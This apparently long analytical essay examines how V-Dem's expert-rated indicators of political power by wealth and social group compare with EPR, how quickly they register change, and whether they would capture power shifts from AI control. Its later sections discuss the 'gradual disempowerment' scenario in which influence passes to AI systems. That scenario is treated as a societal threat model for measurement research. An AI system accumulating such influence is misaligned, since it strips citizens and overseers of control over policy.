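Marquardt compares the EPR and V-Dem scores for the United States. EPR already rates the country as fairly inclusive in the 1940s, because white Americans were in power and made up a large majority. V-Dem's experts gave it a very low score for those years, when southern states kept most black citizens from voting, and the score then rose gradually over several decades. The biggest change in EPR came when Barack Obama became president. EPR reclassified African Americans from excluded to included, which raised the included share by about 12 percentage points at once. The V-Dem score shows no large shift at that time.

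V-Dem seems closer to what happened here. The civil rights laws of the 1960s probably increased black Americans' political power more than one election did, and the EPR figure barely reflects those laws. Coding EPR also takes more judgement than its formula suggests. Robert Weaver became the first black member of a US cabinet in 1966, so EPR's experts evidently require more than a single seat to count a group as included.

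EPR also has the advantage of showing which groups have access to power and which are excluded, whereas a V-Dem score of 1 doesn't identify any group. Researchers can therefore study questions that they couldn't study with a country score. Galindo-Silva (2020), for instance, used data on 569 ethnic groups in 175 countries and found that access to power first rises with a group's relative size and then falls. An agreed list of groups also makes countries easier to compare, since V-Dem's experts on two countries may have very different kinds of group in mind.

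### How closely the two datasets agree

*Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (Vaccaro 2022) reports the closest published correlation. Across 170 countries, EPR's excluded share and V-Dem's index of exclusion by social group, averaged over 1980 to 2006, correlate at 0.48. The social-group indicator is one of that index's five parts, so its own correlation with EPR might be higher or lower.

A correlation of 0.48 means that the two measures share less than a quarter of their variation. By the formula at the start of this section, if 80 percent of the variation in each were real, the true correlation would still be only $0.48/0.8 = 0.6$. The two measures were still the most similar pair among the four main measures of ethnic dominance and exclusion that Vaccaro compared. Measures in this field often disagree, even about things that are easier to observe. Leipziger's *Measuring Ethnic Inequality*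 (2022) compared six measures of economic and social inequality between ethnic groups and found that some were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with each other.

Surveys of ordinary people give the expert scores some independent support. Afrobarometer, a survey organisation, asks people in African countries how often they have experienced discrimination because of their ethnicity. Vaccaro reports that, across just over 30 countries, the share who answer "several times" or more correlates at 0.42 with both V-Dem's exclusion index and EPR. These respondents aren't academics and weren't asked to judge the whole country, so they are unlikely to share many of the experts' errors.

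Many of the largest disagreements between V-Dem and EPR come from differences in which people and groups they count. Marquardt finds that V-Dem's experts rate Qatar and Oman as highly exclusive, while EPR rates them as highly inclusive. Both countries have many foreign workers with no political rights, and EPR leaves out non-citizens, while V-Dem's experts probably include them. In Somalia, EPR doesn't treat clans as separate ethnic groups, though they matter a great deal in politics there. In China, EPR counts most of the population as included because the Han are such a large majority, while V-Dem's experts give the country a low score because minorities have little say in national politics.

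North Korea is more troubling for V-Dem. It has almost no ethnic divisions, so it should score 4 if the question is read literally, but the experts score it very low. They seem to be reporting that hardly anyone in North Korea has power, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

This may be happening to a lesser degree elsewhere. Marquardt used regressions to see which variables predict each measure. The V-Dem indicator was the strongest predictor of the EPR figure, as one would hope. But civil liberties and electoral democracy were the strongest predictors of the V-Dem indicator, ahead of the EPR figure. Marquardt concludes that experts take a country's general level of political inclusion into account when they answer. Democracy may also help minorities gain power, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a fall in the social-group score during a crackdown is only weak evidence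 that one group has gained power relative to another.

### Levels and changes over time

The datasets agree more on which countries are exclusive than on when exclusion changes. In all four African countries that Vaccaro follows from 1980 to 2006, the datasets show different trends. In Zimbabwe, exclusion fell somewhat on V-Dem's index but rose in EPR. In Sierra Leone, it fell clearly on V-Dem's index from about 1995, while EPR's excluded share jumped to its highest level in 2001–02. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, exclusion fell from the late 1990s in EPR but changed little in V-Dem.

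The most striking of the four cases is Rwanda, where a rebel army drawn largely from the Tutsi minority took power in 1994, after the genocide. EPR's excluded share rose sharply, while V-Dem's index fluctuated but showed no major lasting change. The four other parts of the index may have hidden a fall in the social-group score, or the experts may have judged that one exclusive government had replaced another.

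Vaccaro picked these four countries because they were interesting, and the measures agree more closely in a different selection. Marquardt compared V-Dem and EPR for Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the United States from 1946 to 2017 and found roughly similar trends in all but China, although the V-Dem scores usually changed gradually where the EPR figures stayed flat for years and then jumped. Agreement is mixed for whole regions. When the Soviet Union collapsed, average exclusion in Eastern Europe and Central Asia fell steeply on V-Dem's index but rose steeply in EPR. Both could be right, since elections gave many people a say for the first time while some of the new states kept large minorities out of government.

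Marquardt also tried to combine the two datasets by treating EPR as one more expert who rated every country. The model estimated EPR's reliability at 0.57, about half the V-Dem experts' average of 1.15. EPR helped distinguish very exclusive countries from moderately exclusive ones but was poor at separating the more inclusive ones. A country that completely shuts out a small minority looks inclusive in EPR because the minority is small, but may look exclusive to a V-Dem expert because the treatment is so harsh.

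Much research on civil war finds that countries that exclude ethnic groups are more likely to have one, so a good measure of exclusion should help to predict conflict. The simple combination of estimates largely failed to do so. A more elaborate version did help, after Marquardt had added data on discrimination and on the sizes of ethnic and religious groups. This suggests that group size, which V-Dem's question mostly leaves out, matters a good deal for conflict. The result doesn't make the V-Dem indicator wrong, since a small group can lose all its power without starting a war.

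In Torrin, a single event can affect these measures very differently. The merchants got no richer when they bought the television station, so the Gini stayed the same. They belong to the same ethnic group as everyone else, so EPR would record no change. Suppose most citizens had opposed the merchants' last tariff law, and a year of friendly coverage persuades them to support the next one. Policy then matches public opinion better than before, and a study like Gilens and Page's could find that ordinary people had gained influence. The wealth indicator should fall, but it will only if the experts notice how the merchants are using the station.

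## How large a change must be before the scores show it

Even if Torrin's experts notice what the merchants are doing with the television station, people who use the data have to wait for the next release. If only one of the five experts has noticed, the score will hardly move. We can estimate how long the wait is and how many experts have to agree.

### From event to release

Suppose the merchants win the right to choose the head of Torrin's tax office in January 2026. Pask and the other experts read about it, or work it out over the following months from who gets audited. They rate 2026 in V-Dem's next yearly update, V-Dem's staff check the ratings and run the model, and the new scores come out in March 2027, fourteen months after the change. If the merchants had won that right in December 2026, the scores would come out only three months later, but the experts would have had very little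 time to notice the change.

V-Dem releases its scores on a fairly reliable timetable. According to its download page, every version since 2020 has come out in March, and the 2018 and 2019 versions came out in April. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, updated its copy of the social-group indicator on 17 March 2026 and expects the next update in March 2027. The wait for new scores is most awkward when politics changes quickly. The Century Foundation's *Century’s New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* presents the US think tank's own ratings for 2025, published when the established indices still stopped at 2024.

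V-Dem's documents differ on what a yearly score covers. In its release statement for version 16, V-Dem says the scores describe 31 December. Pemstein and colleagues describe them as averages over the year, weighted by how long each situation lasted. The discrepancy doesn't matter if Pask gives one rating for the whole of 2026. But if she enters a lower rating from 1 October, averaging would put only about a quarter of the fall into the 2026 score, and the full fall would not appear until March 2028. V-Dem also estimates scores for individual dates, which avoid this problem.

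### How far apart two scores must be

V-Dem's rule is that two scores differ clearly when their 68 percent intervals do not overlap. If the intervals extend $h_1$ and $h_2$ either side of the scores $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$, this means

$$|\hat{z}_1 - \hat{z}_2| > h_1 + h_2$$

Pemstein and colleagues call this a reasonable rule of thumb, but they prefer a more direct method. A user can subtract the model's 1,800 draws for Torrin in 2025 from those for 2026 and count how many of the differences are negative. If 1,650 are negative, the probability that the country's position fell is about 92 percent. The user can estimate the size of the probable fall from the same differences.

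### A case with five experts

In a simplified case, five experts' ratings each have a weight of 1, and so does the starting estimate, which does not change. By the formula for the weighted average, the variance of the score is $1/(1+5)$, or one sixth. Its square root is about 0.41, so the interval extends about 0.41 on either side of the score. Two scores have to differ by about 0.82 on the latent scale for their intervals not to overlap. For Torrin, that would mean a fall from 1.76 to about 1.0 on the version that runs from 0 to 4.

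One unit is the distance between neighbouring thresholds in the earlier example. If only Pask perceives a drop of one unit, the score falls by one sixth of a unit, or 0.17. If four experts perceive it, the score falls by 0.67, which is too little for the change to be clear. If all five do, it falls by five sixths, or 0.83, which is barely enough. The table shows how large a drop the experts must perceive for the change to be clear.

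| Experts who perceive the drop | Size of drop each must perceive |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.98 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.22 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.63 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.45 |
| 1 of 5 | 4.90 |

The last figure is larger than the whole distance from the lowest threshold to the highest, so Pask can't realistically produce a clear change by herself. A bigger panel helps. If $n$ experts all perceive the same drop $d$, the change is clear when

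$$d > \frac{2\sqrt{n+1}}{n}$$

This gives 0.81 for seven experts, 1.33 for three and 2.83 for the single historian who covers most countries before 1900.

Someone who wants early warning may not need to wait for a clear change. In this example, a fall of 0.82 means a 92 percent probability that power really became less equal, and a fall of 0.39 already means 75 percent. But the lower threshold produces more false alarms. Version 16 has 2025 scores for 179 countries. If every expert made new, unrelated mistakes each year, chance alone would produce a fall of at least 0.39 in about 41 countries and at least 0.82 in about 11, even if nothing had changed anywhere. The real numbers should be much lower, because experts who see no news probably repeat last year's rating, but the ratio between them gives some idea of how many more false alarms the lower threshold produces.

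The example simplifies the model in several ways, and the errors don't all point in the same direction:

- It assumes that V-Dem knows exactly what each expert perceives. In fact V-Dem has only whole-number ratings, which makes the real intervals wider and means that a change must be larger.
- It assumes that V-Dem knows the thresholds and reliabilities, which are also estimates. This has the same effect.
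- It keeps the starting estimate fixed, although the real one falls with the ratings. If all five experts lower their ratings by one, and the standard deviation is 0.8 as in the earlier example, the starting estimate falls by 1.25 and takes the score down by a further 0.21. In this respect real scores respond more than the example suggests.
- It gives every expert a reliability of 1. If all five had 1.15, the average that Marquardt found for V-Dem's experts on the social-group question, a perceived drop of 0.83 would be enough instead of 0.98. Less reliable experts would have to perceive a larger drop.
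- It treats errors in different years as unrelated. If Pask underestimates the merchants by the same amount in both years, her error cancels out of the difference, so the rule demands a larger change than it needs to. Comparing draws solves only part of this problem, because the model makes the same assumption.

It's hard to say which of these matters most, so 0.82 is a rough guide rather than a cutoff. Still, a clear change on one indicator usually seems to require most of the experts on the panel to change their answers by about one full category.

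### Why slow change can stay hidden

A gradual shift might never produce a clear change from one year to the next. Suppose all five experts have the same thresholds and give Torrin a 2, which covers positions from −0.5 to 0.5. They perceive Torrin's position as 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The merchants then gain influence steadily, and the position each expert perceives falls by 0.1 a year.

The first expert reaches the threshold for a 1 after one year, and the others after three, five, seven and nine years. Each lower rating moves the score by about 0.21, counting its effect on the starting estimate, so no single release shows a striking change. The difference from the first year passes 0.82 only in the seventh year, when the fourth expert switches. Slow change is therefore easier to detect by comparing the latest score with those of five or ten years earlier as well as with last year's.

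If all five experts had started at 0.4, nobody would change a rating for nearly nine years. V-Dem would merge those years into one observation with one score. Then all five would switch at about the same time, and nine years of gradual change would look like a sudden shift.

The scale also stops at 0, so where every expert already gives that rating, none can give a lower one if the wealthy tighten their hold on power.

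Experts are unlikely to all notice a shift at the same time, and the first to notice has little effect on the score. V-Dem states that a considerable fall in an indicator typically means that several experts independently agree on it. This protects the scores from one person's mood or carelessness, but it also weakens an early warning from one well-informed person. If only Pask lowers her rating, the score may fall slightly, but her increased disagreement with her colleagues tends to widen the interval, which makes the change harder to detect. She also looks more divergent in V-Dem's yearly check.

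If her colleagues come to agree with her two years later and revise their 2026 ratings, the data will show a clear fall that was not visible in the March 2027 release.

### How a change of experts can look like a change of power

V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* for version 14 warns that some scores have changed significantly since 2012, most likely because experts left rather than because the country changed. It strongly advises against using any score based on three or fewer ratings, and V-Dem publishes the number of ratings next to each score so that users can filter these out. Each remaining expert also has more influence when the panel is small. In the simplified case, one expert who perceives a drop of one unit moves the score by 0.20 on a panel of four and by 0.14 on a panel of six.

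The model can correct for the departure of an expert who was only a strict rater, provided it has good evidence of the strictness, but not for the departure of one who saw the country differently. Suppose two of Torrin's five experts perceive it one unit lower than the others do, and they are replaced by experts who agree with the majority. The score rises by 0.33 even though the merchants' position has not changed.

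V-Dem's method of merging years can make this harder to spot. When an expert stops taking part, the model keeps applying that person's last rating until one of the remaining experts changes theirs. Suppose a sixth expert, who perceived Torrin one unit higher than everyone else, left in 2023. Nobody changes a rating until Pask lowers hers in 2026, which starts a new observation without the sixth expert. If the starting estimate and the other five perceptions were all at zero, the score would fall from 0.14 to −0.17. Nearly half of that fall would come from the sixth expert's departure three years earlier, but it would appear in 2026, the same year Pask noticed something new.

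V-Dem has removed one source of spurious jumps. Up to version 10, a change in an expert's stated confidence started a new observation. Pemstein and colleagues report that this made the estimates jumpy, especially before 1900 and after 2015, when the panels had high turnover. But other errors still occur, as when version 14 included test ratings that V-Dem had not meant to use, for eight countries in and around 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. The wealth and social-group questions belong to one of the affected surveys. V-Dem found the error too late to remove the test ratings before the release.

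A user can guard against much of this by checking the number of ratings before and after an apparent change. Looking at an index also helps. Pemstein and colleagues note that one expert's odd rating has less effect when V-Dem combines several indicators, but combining them also dilutes real changes.

### Hindsight and scores published at the time

Checking whether the latest data show a fall in the year of a famous shift of power would mostly test how well the experts know history. V-Dem began recruiting experts in 2012, and the first of them rated the whole period from 1900 at once, so when they rated 1994, they had already read the memoirs and knew who had won.

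With hindsight, an expert can tell whether a group's hold on power lasted, as the social-group question requires. But the expert may also place all of a slow change in the year that historians now treat as the turning point, which would make the change look sharper than it seemed at the time.

V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, which corrects even recent scores from earlier reports (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). The corrections can be tiny. For the United States in 2006, The Century Foundation cites a score of 0.81 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which combines elections with checks on the government. Pew Research Center (2026), using data that run to 2025, lists 0.80, and the difference may only be rounding. But an index built from dozens of indicators should be steadier than one question with five experts, so this is weak evidence that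 corrections to the wealth indicator are also small.

A fair test of early warning has to use the scores that people could download at the time. For a shift in 2017, that means version 8, released in April 2018. V-Dem keeps its old versions available, so researchers could list the countries where the current data show a clear fall in the wealth indicator, then count how many releases passed before the fall first became clear. The record is short because V-Dem has published yearly updates for only about a decade.

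### South Africa and Russia in hindsight

The end of apartheid is about the easiest test for the social-group indicator. South Africa under white rule fits answer 0, a monopoly by one minority. The 1994 elections ended white political domination (IACL-AIDC Blog, *South Africa's Government of National Unity*, 2024), and afterwards an expert would naturally choose 3, where all groups have some power but some have more. With the thresholds from the Torrin example, the score moves from below −1.5 to above 0.5, a change of at least two units, which is twice what a panel of five needs to show a change when everyone agrees. An indicator that missed this change would be useless, but detecting it doesn't prove much, because the change was obvious without an expert survey.

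South Africa's 2024 election is a harder case. President Cyril Ramaphosa's party, the African National Congress, did badly and formed a government with nine other parties. IACL-AIDC Blog treats this as a significant moment for a deeply divided country. Yet an expert could easily leave the rating unchanged, because answer 3 fits the country both before and after the election, and parties are not the same as social groups. If the election did shift some power between groups, the scores may not show it.

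Russia in the 1990s is more like the shifts an early warning would need to detect, because a few people turned new fortunes into political power. *Why Russia's Democracy Broke* (Miller, 2024) describes how the oligarchs funded the country's political parties in that decade. In the early 2000s, the government eliminated their independent political power.

The first half of this story should lower the wealth indicator, since money was buying more influence. The effect of the second half is much less clear, and experts could reasonably disagree about it. One might raise the rating because wealth mattered less in Russian politics if the rich had lost power to the president. Another might keep it low because ordinary Russians had gained nothing, and a third might lower it because the only rich people with influence were now friends of the government. On a panel of five, if three experts perceive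 a one-unit rise and two a one-unit fall, the score rises by only 0.17. A flat line after 2000 could therefore mean that little happened or that the experts disagreed about a large change.

Published averages can't show how large a change must be before the scores reflect it. Cole's figures in *Poor and powerless* are averages over periods of up to thirty years. They put Ukraine, which had its own oligarchs, 1.62 standard deviations below the mean, but don't show when it reached that level. Even a yearly series for the 1990s would contain only judgements that experts made long afterwards.

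### The United States up to 2025

V-Dem's process can evidently register an abrupt change in the first release after it happens. In March 2026, V-Dem reported that the United States' liberal democracy score had fallen from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop. The sharpest falls were in indicators such as checks on the president, media censorship and academic freedom.

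The release statement gives intervals only for 2025. If the 2024 interval was about as wide, it would have started near 0.69, well above 0.62, so the fall easily passes V-Dem's rule. The fall in the electoral democracy score, from 0.84 to 0.74, is less clear. Its 2025 interval runs from 0.69 to 0.79, and an equally wide interval for 2024 would have started at 0.79, so the two would just touch. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of all yearly scores followed a larger drop. In Pew Research Center's table, the liberal democracy score also fell from 0.83 in 2016 to 0.75 in 2017. If the intervals for those years were as wide as in 2025, they would overlap, and a cautious user would have had to wait for more evidence.

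These are indices of democracy, and neither includes the wealth indicator. They show that V-Dem can report a very visible change quickly, but experts can see far less of the influence that donors gain in private. International IDEA's *Beyond Polarized Narratives* (2024) reports that the US score for economic equality had been falling since 2021 and ranked 57th in the world. That score includes the wealth indicator, but also income inequality, so the fall may have little to do with political power.

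It's also uncertain whether the wealth indicator should have fallen in the United States. *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (Kenworthy 2026) reviews the evidence and finds no clear sign that the gap in influence between the rich and everyone else has widened since the late 1970s. Wealth and campaign contributions did become more concentrated. The richest 0.001 percent of Americans held 1 percent of the wealth in 1979 and 5 percent in the early 2020s. The top 0.01 percent of donors gave 10 percent of campaign contributions in the early 1980s and half in 2024. But in Martin Gilens's data on whose preferences become policy, the gap was small in the 1960s, larger in the 1980s and 1990s, and smaller again under George W. Bush. Another study, covering 1972 to 2008, found no increase either.

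Kenworthy's explanation is that money in politics has diminishing returns, and that rich Americans may already have had about as much influence as money could buy. This is plausible, but Gilens could not study the very richest people separately, because opinion surveys include too few of them to measure their views. If a few thousand people at the very top had gained power over everyone else, including the merely well-off, these studies might not have detected it. A flat wealth score since the 1970s could therefore mean either that power had not shifted or that the experts had missed the shift.

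The experts had a similar problem when they rated 2025. A billionaire was president and had appointed several other billionaires, which suggests a lower rating. But by Kenworthy's count, only two of about ten main policies, the tax cuts and the weaker enforcement of financial rules, were likely to match what rich Americans wanted. Experts who look mainly at who holds office could easily disagree with those who look mainly at whose wishes become policy. If two of five experts perceived a drop of one unit and the other three perceived none, the score would fall by 0.33, well short of a clear change.

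## Whether the questions cover power gained by controlling AI

Experts can only report shifts of power that the questions cover, and neither the wealth question nor the social-group question mentions technology. The AI controllers, meaning the people and organisations that own or direct the most capable AI systems, affect the ratings only if they count as wealthy or as a social group, and if other groups in the same country lose power to them. Only some of the ways they could gain power meet these conditions.

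### Why some people expect a shift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments heed people both because people can vote and protest and because governments need them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, the police and the ministries, so a government that neglects them becomes poorer and weaker. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps explain why states expanded schooling and political rights.

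Even without a coup or a plot, governments would need their citizens less if AI systems took over most of this work. They could tax AI profits instead of wages, and with automated police they would not depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies that replaced workers with AI would also grow richer and could spend some of the money on keeping policy favourable, which would make them richer still.

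The paper's main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still firmly democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But AI could reduce a state's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, since an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices.

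Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They add that much of the power could instead end up with the AI systems themselves. The wealth indicator is much better suited to measuring the first outcome.

### Four premises

The case for using the wealth indicator as a warning rests on four premises:

1. Controlling AI makes people wealthy.
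2. Their wealth brings them political influence.
3. V-Dem's experts notice the influence.
4. The experts lower their ratings.

Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. All four would then hold only 41 percent of the time, or 66 percent if each chance were 90 percent. An argument whose premises are all plausible can therefore still fail fairly often. The last two premises depend on what experts can see and on how many of them have to agree before a score clearly moves. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on the first two.

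### Wealth and control at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Each founder's holding was worth about $23 billion at the closing price, so the first premise seems to hold for them.

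But their control doesn't depend on this wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder decisions but no right to profits. The founders' ordinary shares were worth about 9 percent of the company on the first day. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The seven would then own less than 2 percent of the company between them but still hold the same 50.1 percent of the votes.

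Other people and companies have either control of Anthropic or wealth from it, but not both. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes. A list of the people who made the most money from Anthropic would therefore be a poor guide to who directs its AI systems.

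Wealth also changes much faster than control. The shares opened at $111.50, so each founder's holding lost over $3 billion before the market closed, with no change in who ran the company. V-Dem's experts should ignore both the listing and the fall in price unless they affect politics.

The question is ambiguous about power that comes from control rather than wealth. In its note to the experts, V-Dem is concerned with how far wealth and income translate into power, but the five answers describe only how much power wealthy people have. Suppose officials come to depend on Claude and start deferring to Anthropic's founders. The founders would have this influence even if they had given away every share, so it isn't an effect of wealth as the note requires. It would still count under the answers as long as the founders are rich. Experts have to pick one of the answers, so they would probably count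 it. They would have less reason to count the same influence if it were held by a trustee on an ordinary professional income.

### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos and Fable, then its most advanced models, which the company had launched days earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the company could not easily restrict access by nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers.

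The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links the order to fears that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

The order is evidence against a simple version of the second premise, since one of the world's most valuable companies could not stop the government from taking its best products off the market with a single letter. The quick reversal is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have used its influence or satisfied the government's concerns, or officials may have decided that the order did more harm than good. These explanations have different implications for who holds power, and an expert reading the news could not easily tell which is correct.

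The episode also suggests that a government may gain power from AI by controlling the companies that build it. The wealth indicator is poorly suited to detecting power gained this way.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. One of the two rival networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

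Both networks did poorly. In the closest races, most of the Republicans that either network backed lost. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the AI groups together with cryptocurrency groups. Together they lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

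The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

These defeats count against the second premise, but the money probably achieved more than they suggest. Groups may spend most where their candidate is already in trouble, and the two AI networks sometimes worked against each other. Groups can also gain influence without winning elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and thinks the results have weakened that leverage. If AI groups work the same way, a lawmaker might drop a bill they oppose to avoid becoming their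 next target, before they have spent anything on the race.

An expert rating the United States for 2026 would have little reason to lower the wealth rating because of AI campaign money. But the same donors may have had more success in private meetings about how agencies should apply the rules, and those meetings are harder for experts to see.

### When AI owners gain power

The wealth question works best when AI owners gain influence over lawmakers and ordinary people lose it. Suppose experts give a 3 to Halvia, the hypothetical country with rich mining families and strong unions, and a Halvian AI company then starts providing lawmakers with free research and speechwriting. Within two years, parliament has dropped a tax on data centres and a limit on workplace monitoring, both of which most voters wanted. Ordinary Halvians still get their way on school hours and parks. An expert should now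 choose 2, because people of average income have lost their say on the issues that matter most to the wealthy.

The answer would be different if the company had won only against the mining families, in a dispute about the price of electricity. Some rich people would have gained and others lost, and the balance between rich and poor would not have changed.

This limit could hide a very large change. In Torrin, a couple of hundred merchants dominate politics, and experts give the country a 2. Suppose three of them gain control of an AI system that the other merchants, the newspapers and the ministries can't do without, and the three end up making all the decisions that the two hundred used to make. If $w_i$ is merchant $i$'s share of all political influence in Torrin, the merchants' total share is

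$$W = \sum_i w_i$$

Passing influence from 197 merchants to the other three leaves $W$ unchanged. A measure of concentration would react strongly. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, would here be

$$H = \sum_i \left(\frac{w_i}{W}\right)^2$$

It is 0.005 when two hundred merchants have equal influence and 0.33 when three of them share it all. The wealth question measures something like $W$, so an expert should keep Torrin at 2 unless ordinary people have also lost influence. They may well have, since two hundred merchants sometimes quarrel and ministers can use these quarrels to help voters.

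Some experts might even raise the rating. An expert who counts the richest fifth of households as wealthy would see nearly all of them lose power, so the statement "Wealthy people have a very strong hold on political power" would be false of most wealthy people in Torrin.

A company might also be able to sway politics without having done so. Suppose its AI system drafts most of a government's laws and letters. The company could slant the drafts or threaten to withdraw the system, but so far it has done neither. Most of V-Dem's six signs of power concern what groups do, such as voting and influencing decisions. But one is whether they "are able to set the political agenda", so an expert who takes that wording literally could lower the rating before the company uses its influence.

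An unused ability leaves little evidence, so most experts would presumably wait to lower the rating. A sensible rule is to lower it once officials start adjusting to what the company might do. If a minister shelves a bill because the company would probably object, the company has influenced a decision even if nobody there contacted the minister. Before that point, the rating should mostly stay the same, although a warning would be most useful then.

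### When a leader or a foreign company gains power

Controlling AI could also strengthen a head of government. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) describes how this might happen in China. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that this could create a new elite whose success depends on Xi, so he would need the established party and military elites less. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

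The two questions mostly leave out power gained by controlling AI, because they don't cover the power that comes with holding office. If a president uses state-run AI to monitor opponents and bypass the civil service, and rich and poor lose influence alike, an expert should leave the wealth rating unchanged. The rating should fall if the owners of favoured AI companies also gain a say over policy. It should not fall if they only get contracts and do as they are told, because that makes them richer but no more powerful.

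The social-group rating should fall only if the new arrangement shifts power between groups, for example if the president fills the AI agencies with people from one region, who then exclude everyone else.

A foreign company is an even harder case. Suppose a small country's tax office, courts and hospitals run on AI from one overseas supplier, and the supplier makes the government abandon a privacy law. V-Dem's instructions concern power among groups "within the population", but the company's owners live abroad. An expert should lower the wealth rating only if rich people inside the country gain from the arrangement, perhaps as the supplier's local partners. If they lose influence along with everyone else, the rating should stay the same.

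V-Dem has another question on whether a state controls its own domestic policy, but it concerns control by other states. Coppedge and colleagues explicitly exclude restrictions that come from transnational corporations and international markets, so the supplier's influence would fall outside both questions.

The order to Anthropic shows how arbitrary the limits of the questions can be. Anyone abroad who relied on Fable lost access because of a decision in Washington. If the US government had demanded a change in another country's laws before restoring access, experts on that country could have reported control by a foreign state. They could not have done so if Anthropic had made the same demand for its own reasons.

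### When influence passes to AI systems

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people still vote and politicians still pass laws. But politicians rely on AI systems for advice, drafting and even explanations of the law, so votes matter less. People may be richer, and public services may work better. Experts who judge power mainly by turnout, party membership and seats in parliament could see no change.

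Suppose wealthy people in Halvia have 40 percent of the influence over policy, people of average income have 35 percent and poorer people have 25 percent. AI systems then gain four fifths of the influence, and each group's share shrinks in proportion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy people | 40% | 8% |
| People of average income | 35% | 7% |
| Poorer people | 25% | 5% |
| AI systems | 0% | 80% |

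The ratios between the groups are the same in both columns, so an expert who compares the groups should leave Halvia at 3, although its people have lost most of their power. But no answer fits well. Answer 3 also requires poorer people to have a "significant degree" of power, and 5 percent is hardly significant. Answers 0, 1 and 2 all require wealthy people to have at least a very strong hold on power, and they now have 8 percent. An expert who mainly notices that the three groups are now within a few points of one another might choose 4.

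The experts might depart from the wording, as they seem to do for North Korea on the social-group question, and lower Halvia's ratings because hardly anyone there had power. Users would then learn that something was wrong, but they would probably conclude that the rich or one social group had taken over.

Income groups probably would not all lose influence equally, at least at first. Somebody has to own the AI systems and pay for the computers, and those people would probably keep more influence than others for a while. During that period, the wealth rating should fall for the same reason as in the first Halvian example.

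### Whether AI controllers are a social group

V-Dem's social groups include those based on region or religion, but not those based on socioeconomic status. The political equality survey doesn't define this status, but V-Dem's survey on exclusion defines socioeconomic position by "wealth, occupation, or other economic circumstances such as owning property". AI controllers have their position because of their jobs and what they own, so they belong under the wealth question. An expert shouldn't treat them as a social group, even if the public talks about them as one.

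Region could matter only if power moves to a region's people in general. An example would be a country whose AI industry is all in one province with its own language and party. The province pays most of the taxes, and its party uses this to take the finance and interior ministries in every government. By contrast, Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but a gain in power for its seven founders wouldn't be a gain for the city's residents.

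An expert who had given that country a 4 should now give it a 3, because one group has more power than the others. A lower rating would require a lasting monopoly on power, so experts who had already given the country a 3 would have no reason to change their rating, even if the province became much stronger, as long as the other regions kept some power. The same applies if the people who control the AI come mainly from one caste or religion and use their position to favour its other members.

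V-Dem's question about political power in urban and rural areas would better fit a conflict between cities and the rural areas that host data centres. But that question belongs to the exclusion survey, which V-Dem did not update for its two latest releases.

### Countries already near the bottom

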